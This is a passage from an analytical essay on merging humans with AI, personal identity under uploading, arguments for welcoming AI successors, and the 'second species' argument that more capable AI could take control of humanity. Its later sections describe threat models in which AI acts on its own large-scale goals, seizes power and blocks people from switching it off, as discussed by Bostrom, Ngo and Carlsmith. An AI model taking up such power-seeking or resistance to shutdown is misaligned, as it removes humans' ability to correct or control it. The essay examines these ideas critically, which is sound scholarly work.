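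The share is not fixed, however. An executive may spend an hour choosing a factory site and leave thousands of hours of construction to others. With faster AI, people could take on larger projects, so that each hour of decisions directed far more work. A person could also supervise several AIs at once. These arrangements could work well if the person understood the choices, but understanding a large project also takes time. If the AI wrote the summaries and recommended an answer, the person might just be approving the AI's decisions.

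Anthropic's experience shows why a large gain for individuals may not make a whole organisation equally fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in informal polls, employees thought the company's newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Yet Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, an organisation that did 55% of its work 12 times faster and the rest at the old speed would be about twice as fast overall. The share of Anthropic's work that sped up is unknown, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and progress on benchmarks is not the same as the speed of work.

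### Do people and AI work better together?

Amdahl's law assumes that the human part of the work is necessary. Experiments can test this assumption by comparing a human-AI team with each partner alone.

Chess players began teaming up with computers early. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov with both men using computers, and the match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. They were especially good at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust. For a while, a person with a computer could be stronger than the computer alone, but chess programs have since become so strong that human partners rarely improve on their moves.

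In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone looked for the same pattern across many tasks by combining 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Teams tended to gain when the human was the stronger partner and lose when the AI was. When the AI is stronger, the person has to recognise when it is wrong, and may overrule it when it is right.

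More recent experiments show both benefits and losses. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. One person with AI produced solutions about as good as those of two people without it. But the experiment did not test AI working alone, so we can't tell from it how much the person added.

Bean and colleagues compared people using AI models with the models alone in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). About 1,300 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and tried to work out what was wrong. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used their normal sources, such as a search engine. Some AI users left out important symptoms, and others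 failed to pick the right answer from the AI's suggestions. A better interface might fix part of this, which supports the case for merger. But an interface that carried only what people chose to send would not help someone who didn't know which symptoms mattered.

Experienced workers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial published in 2025, 16 software developers took 19% longer with AI on their own projects, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR tried again with newer tools, the results suggested that AI did speed developers up. But many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which made the sample unreliable.

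At the end of 2026, people still contribute a lot to the work that matters most for the race. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models. The failed attempts to design useful tests also fit this conclusion. Human-AI teams may therefore be the strongest researchers for now, as they once were the strongest chess players. They would lose that position if AI became better than people at judging what to work on.

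### Cyborg horses

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the development of more advanced AI, do not think that merged humans could compete with superintelligence. In "Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the idea to trying in 1908 to build a cyborg horse that could outrun the new Model T Ford. They argue that such a horse may be possible in principle, but that engineers would build fast cars long before they could build the horse, even if the cyborg project had a twenty-year head start.

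In the analogy, engineers would be able to build the car first because it requires only a powerful machine, while the horse also requires a way to join that machine to muscle, bone and nerves. Likewise, a merged human would require both a powerful AI and a detailed understanding of how the brain stores knowledge and skills. Yudkowsky and Soares add that researchers might use even a partial understanding of the brain to improve AI before anyone finished the interface.

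So far, the evidence favours Yudkowsky and Soares over Vinge, who expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building superhuman AI. AI can write software and prove theorems, while the best implants let paralysed people move a cursor about as fast as an able-bodied person can with a mouse.

A merged person could stay ahead of AI for as long as the human part did something important that AI could not. The comparison with horses is misleading in this respect. A horse could offer a car only speed and strength, which the engine already supplied. But the car did need a human driver, because for about a century no machine could steer through traffic safely, so a human and a car together kept pace with cars.

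That makes the analogy weaker for the next few years than for the longer term. Humans and AI already work in teams without implants. But driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and their makers removed the driver rather than looking for a better way to connect one to the car. If AI could eventually do everything the human part does, merger would add a slow component that the AI didn't need.

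### Could biology catch up, or AI slow down?

AI might greatly speed up work on enhancement. It could help geneticists find which variants affect intelligence, or neuroscientists work out how the brain encodes knowledge. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay in favour of merging, argues that augmenting the brain is probably the only way for people to keep up with the changes AI will bring. It suggests that AI might draw on knowledge people have but cannot put into words, and that simple wearable devices or better software may be enough. But it also says that nobody knows whether any of this would let humans keep pace.

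Faster biological research would not shorten childhood, so it would help most with treatments for adults, such as implants or gene therapy for the brain, which could in principle take effect within months or years. No such treatment is known to make healthy people much more intelligent. An AI that could do decades of neuroscience in a few years would also have already overtaken human neuroscientists, and it could probably do AI research equally fast. People might catch up later, but only if whoever controlled the AI wanted to help them.

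AI progress might also slow down by itself. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a company's computing, it can't keep growing faster than the total. METR's figures for November don't show a slowdown yet. Even at threefold a year, AI would go from week-long tasks to career-length tasks in about seven years.

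People could also slow AI down on purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. METR's study covered the same weeks, when Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A slowdown would invalidate the shortest forecasts, but it would have to last a very long time to matter for genetic enhancement.

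### Helping without keeping up

Yudkowsky and Soares favour human enhancement even though they think enhanced humans could not keep pace with AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), they argue that smarter people might work out how to make superintelligence safe without matching its abilities. Similarly, an engineer can design a crane that lifts far more than she can, provided she understands why it won't fall over.

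Yudkowsky and Soares argue that aligning superintelligence is probably possible but too hard for today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a real solution from an appealing mistake. They think handing the problem to AI would be risky, because an AI clever enough to solve it might also be dangerous and people could not check its answer, whereas enhanced humans would have ordinary human emotions and motives. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice their own errors and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't.

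Yudkowsky and Soares compare present researchers with alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold. The example also counts against their argument, since Isaac Newton, among the most intelligent people who ever lived, spent decades on alchemy. Greater intelligence may help people find mistakes, but it can also help them defend a favourite theory. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Newton was still within the human range, but nobody has met anyone beyond it, so that reply can't yet be tested.

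Smaller gains could still be useful. Suppose that embryo selection raised the average IQ of 100,000 children from 100 to 107 and left the spread unchanged. About 565 of them, instead of about 135, would score above 145, the level from which many leading researchers come. That would be about four times as many, even if none of them were cleverer than the best researchers today. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* (If Anyone Builds It) mentions other benefits, such as better treaties and faster medical progress, which might give people less reason to rush towards superintelligence.

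Some people with enhanced intelligence would join AI companies and speed up the technology, as many talented people do now, instead of working on safety. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that a specially enhanced team might try to seize power. To reduce this risk, they would choose visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer enhancement as an alternative to stopping AI development, because it would take time. Enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on the problem, and could not win a race against companies building superintelligence as fast as possible. A halt would have to last until about 2050 before a child conceived in 2026 could begin the research. A pause of two or three years could help only if the treatment worked on adults.

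## Would a person who merged with AI survive, and would humanity?

A person would benefit from merging with AI only if they survived the procedure. The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks some forms of merger could end a person's life without anybody noticing, because the being that woke up afterwards would remember the person's childhood and sincerely claim to be them.

*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes an imaginary clinic in 2045 that sells brain enhancements. One gives customers a savant's gift for mathematics, and another the calm of a Zen master. The most ambitious, Merge, moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud, bit by bit, over five years. Whether Merge would be safe depends on what a person is, and philosophers have disagreed about that for centuries.

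### A pattern that can exist twice

Many people who hope to upload themselves believe that a person is a pattern of information. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water is always changing, but the pattern can last for years. Similarly, the molecules in a brain are replaced all the time while its organisation persists. Patternists usually define the pattern as the algorithm that a brain runs, including its memories and its ways of perceiving and reasoning. They say the person would still exist if a computer ran the same algorithm.

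Schneider tests this view with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to scan his brain and build an android with the same pattern. He expects to wake up in the android, but he climbs out of the scanner in his old body, still dying, while the android goes off to live his life. The company sends Jake to a colony on the moon.

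The android and the man on the moon both have Jake's pattern, so a patternist has to say that both are Jake. But if each is the same person as the Jake who entered the scanner, they must also be the same person as each other. That can't be right, since one could die while the other lived. So having Jake's pattern is not enough to make someone Jake.

A patternist could add the condition that a person must also follow an unbroken path through space and time. The man on the moon would then be the real Jake, because he walked into the laboratory, walked out and flew there, whereas the android began somewhere else. Schneider points out that this condition would ruin the company's business, because a scan would give customers a replacement rather than a longer life.

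### One neuron at a time

Her argument works well against a scan, but less well against gradual replacement. Suppose Anna has a version of Merge in which the electronic parts stay inside her skull. To replace 100 billion neurons in five years, the clinic must swap about 630 every second. Each new part receives and sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces. Anna goes to work throughout and notices no change. Her pattern never stops, and she follows an unbroken path through space, so she passes both of the patternist's tests.

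Suppose instead that the clinic scans Anna's original brain and builds the whole electronic version in one afternoon. Apart from five years of experience, this machine is the same as the one she would have ended up with. But Anna is still there with her old brain, and few people would say that she had moved into the machine. If the machine built gradually is Anna and the one built in an afternoon isn't, the difference must lie in how they came about.

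The clinic could also keep the neurons it removed and reassemble them, as in Thomas Hobbes's puzzle about a ship whose old planks are collected and built into a second ship. There would then be a living brain made of all the original parts of Anna's brain, and an electronic brain with her job and her marriage. The gradual method seemed to avoid the copying problem only because the clinic threw the old parts away.

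Some philosophers hold that people are their brains and bodies, which would make Merge fatal. Schneider takes this view seriously because the brain does a person's thinking. Futurism's *Scientist* quotes her warning that with enough chips "there will be a point at which you end your life". It's hard to say when Anna would reach that point, since no single neuron could make the difference. A defender of the brain view can reply that some men are bald even though baldness has no exact starting point. The reply is fair, but Anna still would not know when to stop adding chips.

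Psychological views tie survival to memory, beliefs and character. Patternism is a computational version of these views, and the copying problem affects them all. On these views, some enhancements could threaten survival even if they leave the brain in place. A chip that turned an anxious, ambitious person into a Zen master overnight might break psychological continuity. Other devices might strengthen it, such as a diary that helps someone with Alzheimer's disease remember her past. Supporters of a narrative view add that people must be able to tell a connected story of their lives. Turner and Schneider wonder whether someone still meets that condition if an app arranges their photographs into the story.

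| What a person is | Neurons replaced one by one | Brain copied in one step | Implant added to a whole brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pattern | Survives | Two people both count as the original | Survives unless the pattern changes too much |
| A pattern on an unbroken path | Survives | Only the original survives | Survives unless the pattern changes too much |
| A brain | Dies at some point | Only the original survives | Survives |
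| A soul | Survives if the soul stays | Depends on where the soul is | Probably survives |
| Nothing, because the self is an illusion | Nobody was there to survive | Nobody was there to survive | Nobody was there to survive |

The last column covers today's implants, whose threads sit among living neurons without replacing them. Turner and Schneider recommend using only devices of this kind, though they warn that even these might change someone too much. They also want regulators to require sellers to tell customers about the dispute over identity, just as drug companies must disclose side effects.

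### Would anyone be conscious?

Anna could also stop being conscious without any change in her behaviour. Turner and Schneider treat this as a separate question from identity, because a copy might be conscious and still not be her. They suggest testing it by replacing a small part of a patient's brain that is involved in consciousness with a chip, then asking the patient what has changed. If the patient said that colours had vanished, the chip would have failed.

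The test could catch a bad chip, but passing it would not show that the chip preserved experience, because a chip that sent exactly the same signals as the old neurons would make the patient say exactly the same things whether or not she experienced anything. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that experience would probably survive such a replacement. Otherwise Anna's experience would fade while she calmly and sincerely kept describing bright colours, and it is hard to believe that a clear-thinking person could be so wrong about her own mind. This is a good reason to expect that she would stay conscious, but it depends on what seems believable, and nobody has run the experiment.

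### Parfit's reply

Derek Parfit thought people in Anna's position were worrying about the wrong thing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined surgeons dividing his brain and putting each half into a different body. People have lived with half a working brain, so if just one transplant succeeded, most of us would say he had survived. If both succeeded, two people would remember his life. They can't both be him, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one, so strictly speaking he would no longer exist. But Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure, since each of the two has everything the single survivor would have had.

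Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has memories, intentions and character that come from the person's present ones, even if that someone is not the same person. He thought any reliable cause would do, including a machine. He discussed a case much like Jake's, in which a man with a failing heart learns that a scanner has made a healthy replica of him on Mars. He held that dying soon afterwards would be about as good for this man as ordinary survival.

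If Parfit is right, Anna should not pay extra for the gradual method when the sudden one gives the same result. She should ask how much of her will be left. Parfit distinguished direct connections, such as remembering a particular day, from continuity, which is a chain of overlapping connections. If each yearly upgrade preserved 90% of the memories and traits she had the year before, the chain would never break, but only 35% of the original would be left after ten years (0.9¹⁰) and 4% after thirty. Parfit would say that Anna has less reason to care about the person thirty upgrades from now, roughly as a teenager cares less about being 80. She could reasonably accept that loss for a longer or richer life, or choose fewer upgrades.

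Jake would not find this comforting, because he is the one on the moon with a tumour and the android's good health doesn't help him. Parfit admitted that he couldn't entirely get rid of this reaction himself, although he believed it was mistaken. His argument about the divided brain is strong, but I don't expect many people to stake their lives on it. The risk also depends on the person. Someone about to die loses very little if uploading fails, while a healthy thirty-year-old could lose fifty years. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reports that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised when he dies. He is risking much less than he would by buying Merge.

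### Humanity's children

If the brain view were true and millions of people bought Merge, they would all die, and their families might never find out. The machines that took their place would go on running the shops and hospitals. By the standards of this debate, humanity would have been replaced, but some writers think that even if machines replaced us openly, it need not be a tragedy.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known case for this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second and drew a graph of how much computing a dollar could buy. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports that the lines for humans and machines crossed in 2028. In 2026, Moravec said the forecast was more or less on course.

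Moravec welcomed the machines because he thought they could inherit human culture. Humans inherit culture as well as genes, he reasoned, and culture is already stored partly outside our bodies, in libraries and computers. Once machines could maintain and improve themselves, they could carry it on without us, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job", a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*. He expected the human race to be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In an interview excerpted in Elon University's *Superhumanism*, he said that this would no more be extinction than a new generation of children is.

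The comparison leaves out that children don't normally push their parents aside while the parents are still healthy, and that one couple's children don't stop other people from having their own. Moravec also suggested that the robots might resurrect us. If they did so from records, they would be making new people with our memories, so Jake's problem would apply here too.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that succession is coming whether people like it or not. In 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

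1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or people augmented by AI will take over. Patel accepted all four steps of his argument, but the first is weaker than it looks. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without agreeing on how to run the world. AI is more profitable and harder to give up, so governments might still fail to stop it, but they would not need a world government to try.

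Even a sound argument of this kind would show only what will happen, and Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming it. He sees designed minds as the next great stage of the universe after stars, planets and life. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he says people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He told Patel that we can choose whether to see them as our offspring.

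Patel replied that calling AIs family would not settle much, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of Nazis. He wanted people to treat AI as good parents treat a child, passing on honesty and a refusal to do harm but not planning its whole career. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone shares, but agreed that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, because nobody can make sure that succession is voluntary if nobody can control how it happens.

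### A successor worth having

Others would accept only some successors. In *Richard Sutton* and other episodes of his "Worthy Successor" series, the podcast host Daniel Faggella asks researchers what should come after humanity and how to create it. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He thinks it would be silly to insist on keeping the species as it is if AI could carry the flame further and have better experiences than ours.

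Faggella's view depends much more than Sutton's on whether machines can be conscious. If machines felt nothing, they would not preserve what he values, however intelligent they were. Moravec thought machine awareness would grow into something comparable with ours, but no one has a test that could confirm it, so people might hand over the world and never learn whether they had made a worthy successor. Faggella must also assume that good experiences matter equally whoever has them, and that they can make up for the loss of the people who were here before. Many people don't value their own children that way, since they would not exchange a daughter for a happier stranger.

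### Extinction under another name?

The philosopher Émile Torres calls all of this "pro-extinctionism", the view that humanity should die out and be replaced by some kind of posthuman. Torres applies the label to Altman in the Truthdig article. Humans would be extinct whether superintelligence killed everyone or everyone became software to survive. Torres (2026) argues in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that uploaded minds would be a new species because they would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories directly.

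Torres takes Altman's essay to mean the most extreme kind of merger. Altman did say in 2016 that he would love to upload his brain, but his essay allows for much milder kinds too. He also wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". People with implants would still be *Homo sapiens*, so the charge of extinction applies far better to uploading than to merger in general.

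Even with uploading, extinction can mean different things. Palaeontologists speak of pseudoextinction when a species disappears because its descendants have changed enough to get a new name, which doesn't require anyone to die early. Everyone freely choosing to upload would resemble pseudoextinction if uploading preserved people, but would be accidental mass suicide if it didn't. The dispute between Torres and the uploaders therefore depends partly on whether a person survives uploading, as Jake did if he woke up in the android.

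But Torres has another objection that would stand even if uploading worked perfectly. Most people would not choose to become software, and the billionaires who owned the computers would have little reason to give everybody access. Whoever ran the machine would also have control over the people uploaded to it, possibly for ever. Torres expects those left behind to be enslaved and then to die out. That is a prediction about how the powerful would behave and doesn't follow from the definition of a species, but Moravec and Sutton have less to say about it than about the rest of Torres's case.

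### Who decides?

An adult can agree to an operation on her own brain, but she can't decide for her neighbours, and humanity has never held a vote or signed a treaty on whether it wants a successor. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, recounts a Silicon Valley dinner at which, by one guest's account, the host congratulated everyone on being the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since uploading was supposed to make it unnecessary.

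Children can't consent either. Olson reports in *Boosting your brain with a chip carries a price* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something similar can augment them, because young brains adapt easily. Parents already make large decisions for their children, such as where they grow up and what language they speak. But a child raised with an implant might depend on it for ordinary thinking, and on a company to maintain it. When Second Sight, which made retinal implants, ran into financial trouble, its patients could no longer count on repairs.

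Adults may have less choice about merging with AI than it seems. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in April 2026 that his listeners would eventually put a chip in their brains. "Someone you work with will get it first," he said. He predicted that his listeners would hold out for a while, as they had with smartphones, and then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with" (quoted in Center for Genetics and Society, 2026).

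Phoenix describes merger as the next "major transition", a biologist's term for events in which separate living things join into a new whole. In his talk *Why humans should merge with AI*, he urges people to "eat the AI". The usual example of one organism absorbing another in this way is the bacterium that came to live inside another cell and became the mitochondrion, which supplies our cells with energy. It has since lost nearly all its genes and can't live alone. If the machine part of a hybrid mind kept growing, as Kurzweil expects, the human part might end up similarly reduced and dependent.

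Phoenix's prediction about work could come true even if nobody wants a chip. Suppose two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and each counts the cost and risk of surgery as a loss of 1 point. If only one has a chip, she gains 3 points from her advantage, or 2 after subtracting the surgery, and he loses 3. If both have one, the advantages cancel out and each is down 1 point. Each is therefore better off with a chip whatever the other does, scoring 2 instead of 0 if the other has none and −1 instead of −3 if the other has one. So both have surgery, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

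Implants might also make people better at their jobs, so both colleagues could benefit. But someone who believed that the chip would gradually end her life would still have to choose between the operation and her career. No implant yet gives healthy workers an advantage, so this pressure is a forecast. Smartphones are only partial evidence for it, because people can put a phone away.

Schneider calls the idea that people must merge with AI to survive "very twisted", according to SoylentNews (2026). It also reports that American states run by both parties are passing laws to protect data from people's brains. Those laws could stop an employer from spying through an implant, but not from promoting whoever got the most done. Sports federations face a similar problem with drugs, and they ban some even for athletes willing to take the risk, so that the rest can compete without them. A ban on implants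 at work would protect people like Anna's reluctant colleagues in the same way, but it would also stop Anna from using one there.

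## Why might AI subdue humans as humans subdued animals?

People can refuse a brain implant, at least in principle, but they might not be able to refuse an AI successor that nobody chose. The best-known reason to expect this is the second species argument, which holds that AI more capable than humans would control humanity's fate, as humans control the fate of other animals.

### From Butler to Ngo

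This comparison predates computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, who was farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press in Christchurch under the name Cellarius. He argued that people were building their own successors as the leading power on Earth. Machines, he wrote, had advanced from the lever to the steamship much faster than any animal or plant evolves, and humans would eventually be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

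Butler was at least half joking, and he expected the machines to be kind masters. They would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, so they would look after people as a farmer looks after livestock. He still called for the immediate destruction of every machine. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) returns to the idea, warning that humans might come to rank as low compared with machines as "the beasts of the field" do compared with humans.

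In a lecture from about 1951, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and he cited *Erewhon*. In a radio talk that year, he considered keeping machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but thought humans should still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He compared the danger with being overtaken by pigs or rats, which people do not worry about because those animals have shown no sign of getting cleverer.

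In his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom used chimpanzees to answer the suggestion that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI. He said that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man of the same weight (later studies put it nearer one and a half times), yet the future of chimpanzees depends more on humans than on chimpanzees. He asked why chimpanzees had never switched humanity off. His answer, which AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* reprints, was that a human is "an intelligent adversary" who anticipates threats and plans around them. He added that a superintelligence would do this better.

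Bostrom is right that an off switch is little use against an AI that can stop people from using it. But chimpanzees never knew that humans were a threat, so they are a poor guide to what people would do. People were discussing the threat from machines before anyone had built a computer, and they can design the off switch before any AI is clever enough to block it.

In the *Scientific American* article "Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?" (2016), Stuart Russell imagined that gorillas had accidentally created humans and supposed that the gorillas would now regret it. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he named the question of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines the "gorilla problem".

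The AI researcher Richard Ngo coined the phrase "second species argument" in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), which gives the most detailed version of the argument. Ngo argued that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI becomes better than humans at the tasks that keep them in control, and does not want to obey them, humanity might become the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

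### The argument in steps

| Step | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Humans control the fate of other species because of their cognitive abilities. | The comparison with animals |
| 2. AI will exceed those abilities. | The comparison assumes it, and Ngo argues for it |
| 3. AI will act on large-scale goals of its own. | Ngo's addition |
| 4. Those goals will conflict with human ones. | Ngo's addition |
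| 5. So humans will lose control of their future. | The conclusion of both versions |

In the simplest version of the argument, as AI Impacts sets it out, humans usually get the land that they and other animals both want because humans are more cognitively capable. On this reasoning, anything more capable than humans would get its way over them.

This shortcut is not enough, because being surpassed doesn't by itself mean being displaced, as the chess example showed. Ngo therefore adds that the AI will be an autonomous agent with large-scale goals, and that those goals will be misaligned in a way that comes at the expense of what humans want. An AI that composed music nobody liked would not meet the misalignment condition unless it also took something people needed, such as electricity for hospitals.

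Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) explains why goals matter so much by comparing AI with radioactive contamination. An AI that wanted to keep its power would try to defeat the people who wanted to take it away, whereas contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or to stop anyone from removing it.

Some critics reject the second step because they think "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank minds in a single order. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, but that would not help the animals that survive "only because we deign to allow it".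 Some later experiments suggest that people can match chimpanzees' memory with practice, but Russell's reply works even if he is wrong about it. One party can control another without being better at everything, as British rule in India showed.

Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of this outcome unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. In his closing chapter, he says it depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what it is doing, how tightly they constrain it and how well they cooperate with one another. He is most confident that people will build superintelligent AI and least confident that it will be an agent with large-scale goals. He worries that his arguments about goals treat AI too much like a person.

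Ngo replies that intelligence was not enough for humans either. They also had a relentless drive to survive and thrive, so nobody can predict what AI will do without considering its motives. This is a fair defence, but it exposes a weakness in the comparison with animals. Humans and gorillas both evolved to want food, safety and offspring, so reasoning from gorillas to AI assumes that AI would have similar drives, which the argument has to establish. Whether AI would have them depends partly on how people design and train it.

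### Suggestive but not airtight

Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, calls the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". One of his reasons is that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants, which are far cleverer than moths but do not dominate them. So a large gap in intelligence doesn't always give the cleverer animal control. Intelligence may bring control only above some level, or only together with other things such as culture, and a superintelligence might or might not meet those conditions.

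Carlsmith's next reason is that humans have only limited control over other species. In 1932 the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns against some 20,000 emus that were damaging wheat farms. It withdrew after killing fewer than a thousand by its own count. People have fought rats for centuries, yet rats still live in nearly every large city. Russell's claim that other species survive only with human permission is roughly true of chimpanzees but not of rats.

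Carlsmith considers it a more important objection that people can influence many aspects of how they build AI and what powers they give it, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He adds that this influence might still be too weak to produce the results people want.

In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith says that when he has only two sentences to explain the risk from AI, he still often uses something like "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." But he regrets that this comparison presents a new kind of mind only as a threat, leaving out wonder, curiosity and care. His example of a better relationship is Craig Foster, a filmmaker who dived every day to visit a wild octopus until she would rest on his chest. But as Carlsmith notes, Foster had little to fear because he was more powerful than the octopus. His other example is Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears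 and spent thirteen summers among them before one killed and ate him.

### What humans have done to other animals

Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly half of all mammal species heavier than 44 kilograms died out, including mammoths and giant ground sloths. Of 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 are left. The losses were heaviest in Australia and the Americas, where humans arrived late, and lightest in Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans. The climate was also changing, and researchers disagree about how much that contributed, but many of the species that died out had survived earlier climate changes.

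Wild mammals now make up a small part of all the mammals alive. In 2023 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel published these estimates of total body weight:

| Mammals | Million tonnes | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Livestock | 630 | 58% |
| Humans | 390 | 36% |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 | 4% |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 | 2% |

Humans weigh about 20 times as much in total as all wild land mammals, and dogs alone weigh about as much as those mammals. There are about two and a half kilograms of wild land mammal per person.

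Gorillas, the animals in Russell's example, have done badly, though some of the four subspecies have done worse than others. The most numerous, the western lowland gorilla, had about 360,000 members in 2013, and its numbers were falling by 2.7% a year, a rate that would halve them in about 25 years. Fewer than 300 Cross River gorillas remain. Grauer's gorilla, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, fell from about 17,000 in the mid-1990s to an estimated 3,800 by 2015. A later survey raised the estimate to 6,800, which would still be a fall of 60%.

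Mountain gorillas have partly recovered. A 1981 census found about 250 of them in the Virunga mountains, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Congo. By 2016 there were 604, and another 459 lived in a separate Ugandan forest in 2018. That year the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved them from "critically endangered" to "endangered". The recovery took a great deal of human work, with guards following some groups every day and vets treating injured gorillas in the wild. Between 1967 and 2008, the number of Virunga gorillas accustomed to people grew by about 4% a year, while the number of others slowly declined.

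Humans have treated other animals in at least five ways:

| Fate | Example | What humans wanted | What happened to the animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Steller's sea cow | Meat for fur hunters | Gone by 1768, 27 years after Europeans first described it |
| Confinement | Gorillas in zoos | Display, research and breeding | Safe and well fed, but unable to leave |
| Domestication | Cattle | Milk, meat and labour | About 1.5 billion alive, while their wild ancestor died out in 1627 |
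| Protection | Mountain gorillas | Conservation and income from tourists | More than 1,000 alive, dependent on guards and vets |
| Neglect | Field mice | Nothing | Free to live on whatever land people leave them |

Of these outcomes, only extinction amounts to being replaced. Confined, domesticated and protected animals are displaced, because humans decide where they live and often whether they breed. Neglected animals keep more control over their lives until humans want to build on the land they live on.

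A species can also survive in large numbers without living well. Cattle have the greatest total weight of any land mammal, and chickens outnumber every other kind of bird. But people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens only a few weeks old. Butler claimed in his letter to The Press that eating meat had made animals happier on the whole, because people took good care of their stock. He was writing before factory farming, and few people who have seen inside a broiler shed would agree with him today.

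What later happened to horses also tests Butler's argument that masters are kind to those they need. American farms and cities depended on about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s. By 1960, when tractors, lorries and cars had taken over the work, there were about 3 million. People bred fewer horses and sent many of the surplus animals to slaughter because they no longer needed them, not out of hostility. If machines treated humans as humans treated horses, they would be kind only while they needed human workers. AI companies still need people to build chips and run power stations, but Butler thought machines might one day reproduce without human help.

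### Land and food

Most of the animals that humans have harmed were useful to them or in their way. In 2016, Sean Maxwell and colleagues studied the threats to 8,688 threatened or near-threatened species. People were overexploiting 72% of them by hunting, fishing, logging or collecting, and farming threatened 62%. Farms cover nearly half of the world's habitable land, and most of that farmland is used for grazing or growing animal feed.

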